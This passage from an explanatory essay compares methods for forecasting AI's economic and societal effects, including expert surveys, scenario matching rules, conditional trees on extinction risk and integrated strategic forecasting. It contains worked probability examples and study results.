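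Combining several people's medians can also create a gap. Suppose three economists all expect growth of 3% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 10% and 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.1%, 2.1% and 2.4%, with a median of 2.1%. The average chance of rapid progress is 20%, so weighting the two growth forecasts by that average gives 2.2%. The results differ by 0.1 percentage points, about as much as in the real survey, even though each economist is consistent.

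The close match also results partly from how Karger and colleagues ran the survey. They checked that each person's probabilities added up to 1 and that the overall forecasts were compatible with the separate ones, then invited people to revise any that failed either check. They say this made little difference to the combined results.

The ranges that people gave were less consistent. If an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and growth in that scenario has a variance of 4, the scenario alone contributes 1.2 to the overall variance, so an overall variance of 1 is impossible. Karger and colleagues found such contradictions in 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, although the curves they fitted to the answers may have produced some of them.

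Some disagreements change the weighted total for growth more than others. Replacing the economists' odds with the figures first reported for LEAP (28%, 49% and 23%) raises it from 2.59% to 2.74%. Keeping the economists' odds but using the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth under rapid progress raises it to 2.84%. If rapid progress led to 30% growth, the top of the range in Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI, the total would be 6.3%.

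Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about the odds of the scenarios for only 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagreed mainly about AI's progress and not about its economic effects. However, two people forecasting growth after "rapid progress" may have been imagining different AI systems, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be about AI.

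### The dispute over "best matching"

LEAP's first results drew two criticisms in online discussions in November 2025. One critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed large advances, and put the chance of it happening by 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Someone who expected AI to stop improving could only choose "slow" as the nearest option. The scenarios covered every outcome only because respondents were choosing the best match. The 28% for slow progress therefore included every outcome closer to the slow scenario than to the others, even no progress at all, but the institute had reported it as the chance of the slow scenario itself.

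A LEAP researcher agreed to add "best matching" to the report but defended the three options. The researcher said the panel could understand that "slow" included anything slower, and that a longer list would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. LEAP had other questions for more extreme possibilities. Some respondents had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Later evidence suggests that the critic was too dismissive of at least one part of the description. The 12-hour software tasks in the British government's report are close to what the slow scenario requires for coding. However, test tasks are usually tidier than paid jobs, and the result is not evidence about robots and dishwashers.

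The critic also worried that calling such advances "slow" would make them seem unremarkable and lead people to give higher odds of faster progress. The experiments on partition dependence give some reason to expect this. In the simple model used earlier, with a weight of 0.7 on considered judgement, someone whose considered probability of rapid progress is 5.7% will answer 14% when there are three options. Adding a fourth, such as "little or no progress", lowers the answer to 11.5%. To measure the real effect, the institute would have to give different versions of the list to different people.

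The other criticism was about what the institute had asked. LEAP respondents had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute had reported their answers as probabilities. The two can be very different. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is:

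0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

This respondent should answer 36%, not 23%. Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The share and the probability are the same if respondents expect the panel to be unanimous and correct, but a panel with such varied opinions about AI may well not be.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute penalises the square of the error, so respondents do best by giving the expected share, 36%. If it penalised the size of the error instead, they would do best by giving the median share, 20%. Few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and if others did too, the average mixes answers to different questions.

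The institute asked about the panel's votes because it can count them and reward whoever predicted them best, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. The critics suggested also asking people for their own probabilities, even though nobody could score those.

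By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. One of the researchers pointed out that other evidence supported the report's main findings, and the critics agreed that the error affected only one of 18 questions.

Karger and colleagues did treat the answers to their own survey as probabilities, and checked that they added up to 1. But they too asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. An economist who thought the panel might be wrong would have had to allow for that, so the 14% for rapid progress may not exactly match how likely the economists themselves thought it was.

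### Turning descriptions into a partition

A matching rule assigns every possible outcome in 2030 to the scenario description it most resembles. If a scenario counted only when every detail came true, most of the probability would go to "none of these", because detailed scenarios rarely come true in full.

The rule has to specify how to weigh the details. The institute's descriptions cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (acting independently) and robotics. Suppose that by 2030 AI has reached the rapid level in research and problem-solving, the moderate level in creativity and agency, and only the slow level in robotics.

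| Matching rule | Best match |
|---|---|
| Average the five areas, counting slow as 1 and rapid as 3 | Moderate (2.2) |
| Count only research and problem-solving | Rapid (3) |
| Require AI to reach a level in every area | Slow (1) |

Respondents who disagreed about the rule could give different odds even if they expected the same future. Uneven progress is also quite plausible. Karger and colleagues report that when respondents departed from the descriptions, they most often assumed that AI would advance faster at mental work and slower at robotics.

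The British government's scenarios would need a similar rule before anyone could give them probabilities that add up to 1. One option is to score 2030 on the six uncertainties and choose the scenario whose scores have the smallest total difference from it. Suppose 2030 scores 3 for capability, 2 for distribution and access, 4 for security, 4 for adoption, 3 for labour displacement and 2 for global cooperation. It differs from Transformation Economy by 4 points and from Augmented Growth by 6, so it counts as Transformation Economy. But if the rule left out global cooperation, 2030 would differ from both scenarios by 3 points, and forecasters would also need a way to break ties.

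## Conditional trees and other ways to combine the methods

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely whole AI scenarios were. Forecasters can instead estimate the chances of nearer events that would show which scenario is unfolding. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed this in *A Better Crystal Ball* to combine the long view of scenario planning with usable numbers. Several groups have since tried it, and Tetlock and his colleagues at the institute have developed a way to measure how informative each forecasting question is.

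### Early signs of each scenario

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios cover too many possible futures to guide strategy, while forecasts cover too little of the future. Their example is a set of four scenarios for China in 2050, which RAND published in 2020. China dominates the world in one, leads in Asia and some other regions in another, stagnates in the third and falls into crisis in the fourth. A government can hardly build a strategy around all of these. A forecaster could estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but that is little help in judging China's power in 2050. Forecasters can't forecast that power directly, because even the best forecasters' accuracy approaches that of random guessing for events three to five years away.

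Cross-impact analysis builds scenarios from a list of events, whereas Scoblic and Tetlock start with scenarios and derive a cluster of short-term questions from each. For the scenario in which China dominates, they suggest asking whether China will control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will have a bigger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. If the forecasts for a whole cluster move in the same direction, the government should consider changing its strategy.

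American intelligence analysts have watched for warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock see two weaknesses in this practice. People who have imagined a scenario tend to find evidence for it, and they are poor at recognising which current events will matter. Precise questions leave less room to interpret events to fit the scenario, and a varied cluster of questions keeps one sign from counting too much. A forecast can also change before anything has happened, and the US Navy would want to know if the chance of China taking Itu Aba rose from 10% to 20%.

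A question can only help distinguish between scenarios if its answer is more likely in some than in others. Growth above 10% would have been good evidence that China was on its way to dominance. Lower growth was much more likely, but it was only weak evidence against dominance, because a country can become dominant without growing that fast in any particular year.

### Foretell and the problem of shared signs

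The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simpler version of the proposal on a forecasting site called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three scenarios for 2025:

- Tense Economic-Security Balance: tensions between the US and China rise, and the American AI industry booms.
- Domestic & Securitized: tensions rise, and the industry declines.
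- Virtually Integrated: tensions fall, and the industry booms.

They left out the fourth combination after experts said it was unlikely. For each scenario they listed trends that would lead up to it, then found quantities that would measure those trends. To measure tension between the US and China, for example, they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American public opinion and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

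About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast these quantities. CSET compared the crowd's average forecast with a projection of the past trend:

trend departure = (crowd's forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% range

For trade between the US and China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with a range $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, a departure from the projection of −0.8 range widths. Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5, so the crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5. Over the first 16 quantities with known results, CSET found an average error of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projection. The sample is small, and some forecasters may have seen part of the data before they answered. The result is still encouraging for short-term forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the quantities pointed to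 the right scenario.

Two of the three scenarios involve rising tensions, so they share several early signs. The table uses invented probabilities to show what a planner could learn from a fall in trade with China and from strong revenue at large technology companies. It treats these two signs as independent within each scenario.

| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of a fall in trade | Probability after the fall | Chance of strong revenue | Probability after both |
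|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 30% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 61% |
| Domestic & Securitized | 30% | 90% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Virtually Integrated | 20% | 20% | 6% | 80% | 9% |
| Anything else | 20% | 50% | 15% | 50% | 14% |

After the fall in trade, both tense scenarios look more likely than before, but neither looks more likely than the other. A planner would know to prepare for tension, but would need the second sign to know whether to prepare for a boom or a slump. Page and colleagues were in a similar position in October 2020. Their forecasts favoured the two tense scenarios, but the crowd's expectations for commercial investment in AI favoured the boom only slightly.

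Page and colleagues could have scored each scenario by averaging the trend departures, but they decided against it because they had too few measures and averaging would have magnified any errors in choosing or weighting them. Those errors could have been large. The crowd expected remote jobs for software engineers, a sign of Virtually Integrated, to exceed the trend by 5.2, while no other departure was larger than 1.1. A simple average over each scenario's predictors, counting departures in the wrong direction as negative, would have given Virtually Integrated 0.86, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.33 and Domestic & Securitized −0.86. That single measure would have put Virtually Integrated first, although Page and colleagues considered it the least likely scenario.

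### How informative is a question?

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a question. Let U be the distant outcome and C a nearer event that might happen first. The value of information is the average change in the forecast for U, weighted by how likely each answer is:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

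D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster gives C a 20% chance and puts the probability of U at 13% if C happens and 3% if it doesn't. The forecaster's current probability for U must then be 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 5%.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | New probability of U | D | Probability × D |
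|---|---|---|---|---|
| C happens | 0.2 | 13% | 0.0688 | 0.0138 |
| C doesn't happen | 0.8 | 3% | 0.0070 | 0.0056 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0194 |

If the forecaster gives U a 5% probability, learning whether U will happen would be worth 0.286 on the same scale, the most any question could be worth. The question about C therefore removes 0.0194 ÷ 0.286, or about 6.8%, of the forecaster's uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues use this percentage to compare people who start with very different probabilities.

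An event has to be both uncertain and relevant to score well. If C had only a 1% chance of happening, and still raised the probability of U to 13%, answering the question would remove about 0.2% of the uncertainty about U. Scenario planners use similar criteria to choose critical uncertainties.

A high score doesn't make a question useful for a decision. A government that would act only if the probability of U was above 20% would do nothing at 5%, 13% or 3%, so the answer wouldn't change its decision. With a threshold of 10%, it would act if C happened.

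### The conditional trees study

McCaslin, Tetlock and colleagues used this measure to test a method of finding good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. In hour-long interviews, they asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for their probability of extinction. They then usually asked each person for an event by about 2030 that had at least a 10% chance and would greatly raise that probability. Assuming it had happened, the person named a second event by about 2050, then a third by about 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the risk changes if an event happens or doesn't.

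The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One interviewee imagined AI shutting large numbers of people out of some important part of life. In the question based on that answer, this would count as happening if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then considered a shorter list in more detail. The final comparison was between 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some of the results.

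| Question | Source | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel or other basics by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
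| AI passes a particular version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year on its own by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but this result was not statistically significant. The average 2030 question from the interviews would remove only about 1.2% of these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with little more than 0.1% for the average popular question.

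One superforecaster had a large effect on the result. This person gave AI shutting people out of basic services only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That implies that half of this person's estimated extinction risk came from scenarios in which that happens, so the question scored 25% on this person's answers. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the interview questions would have been about six times as informative as the popular ones.

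The researchers also chose the two sets of questions differently. They picked most of the interview questions for their high scores in a quick first round, which used the same eight superforecasters, and the platform questions for their popularity. Two other interview questions, picked at random from those with low first-round ratings, scored only 0.02% and 0.26%, much like the popular ones. Some of the interview questions' advantage may therefore come from the filtering rather than the interviews. The researchers could have separated the two effects by putting the hundreds of AI questions on the platforms through the same filter.

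The scores also depend on whose views they measure. Eleven experts, who on average gave extinction a 17% chance, rated some of the same questions. The most informative question for them was whether there would still be no safe, general AI by 2070, which removed 14.7% of their uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The researchers had asked five colleagues who knew the experts well to predict which questions the experts would find informative. For 2030 these predictions were misleading, and a question the colleagues had rated in the bottom half came second.

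All these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again once the first questions resolve in 2030. They also found that many participants struggled to give consistent conditional forecasts. If C has a 50% chance and U has a 10% chance given C, U must have at least a 5% chance overall, but people sometimes gave a lower figure and were asked to revise it.

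*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating inconsistent estimates as useful information. Suppose someone gives U a 10% chance, then gives C a 20% chance and says U would be 45% likely with C and 5% likely without it. Those answers imply a 13% chance of U. Thinking about C evidently changed the person's view of U, but, as with unpacking, the new figure isn't necessarily better.

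Seven of the superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. These combinations form a partition, and each could serve as the outline of a scenario. Across all 16, the average risk of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to about 10% if all four events happened and fell to about 0.3% if none did. In the main survey, the superforecasters' average had been only 0.25%. Two of the superforecasters had since roughly quadrupled their estimates, perhaps because of recent events or because working through the combinations had changed their minds. The second explanation would fit the experiments on unpacking.

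### From early signs to distant outcomes

An early sign usually becomes less informative as the outcome gets further away. Suppose a research breakthrough would triple the chance of rapid AI progress from 20% to 60%, and a catastrophe has a 10% chance with rapid progress and a 2% chance without it. If the breakthrough matters only because it speeds up progress, it raises the risk of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%, less than double. Each further step between the sign and the outcome would weaken the effect more.

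The experts' answers in the conditional trees study fit this pattern. Questions due by 2030 removed an average of 0.63% of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions due between 2040 and 2070. The superforecasters' answers showed no clear difference between the two periods. If the experts are right, the questions most informative about extinction are also the ones forecasters are least likely to answer well.

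In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters to test early signs of faster AI progress. They asked for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI first outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, removing most of the disagreement almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their estimates. A high score on a test of day-long research tasks would change little, because many of them already expected one by 2027.

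The same survey asked about extreme effects on society, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but this did not close the gap. Many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such effects. Seeing AI research speed up would therefore not settle the disagreement about its effects on society. Karger and colleagues found something similar for economic growth, where economists disagreed more about the effects of each scenario than about its odds.

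People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same sign. If there is no safe, general AI by 2070, the experts would raise their probability of extinction by about half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed no safe general AI would probably mean no general AI at all. Since a "no" could mean either that AI is dangerous or that progress has stalled, a forecaster would need a second question to tell which.

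### Integrated strategic forecasting

Foretell became part of a larger government forecasting programme, INFER, in January 2022, and this later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *Issue Decomposition* (2022), a guide from the initiative, describes how its staff broke broad issues into smaller questions and then put the forecasts back together. In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a fuller procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. One of its three authors, Molly Hickman of Metaculus, had also worked on the conditional trees study. The procedure has five steps:

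1. Agree on the topic, the period it covers and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios, then break them into drivers and observable signals. Turn the signals into precise questions and keep those with a high value of information.
3. Arrange the questions in a map that shows which driver each one belongs to.
4. Collect forecasts and use both the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to revise the scenarios. Reconsider the assumptions behind a scenario when an answer is surprising.
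5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning decisions, then repeat the process.

In the British government's Open Frontier scenario, for example, one driver is competition from AI models that anyone can download. A signal would be the gap between the best of these and the best private model, and a question might be whether the gap on a named test will be below five points at the end of 2027. If forecasters came to think this unlikely, the team might give the scenario less attention or rewrite it so that cheap AI spreads some other way.

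The fourth step is the hardest to specify. The team can use Bayes' rule to work out how an answer should change the odds of the scenarios, but only if it has estimated how likely that answer is in each scenario, as in the invented Foretell table. Without those estimates, the team has to judge how much a change in the forecasts matters. It could then go back to noticing mainly the evidence that fits a favourite story, the habit that Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to prevent.

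Conditional trees also take a lot of work to build. The conditional trees study needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. Language models might do some of this work. In a small, informal contest at a 2023 forecasting conference, people in a blind comparison judged questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative on average than questions other participants had written.

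No published trial appears to compare decisions made with and without integrated strategic forecasting. RAND and Metaculus themselves call the approach exploratory. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasts to methods that intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning, so that analysts don't have to learn a wholly new system. This might make them more willing to use the forecasts. However, according to *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a paper from the think tank fp21, a study of two American government forecasting efforts found that policymakers essentially ignored the results. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has now closed, and its website is a read-only archive.
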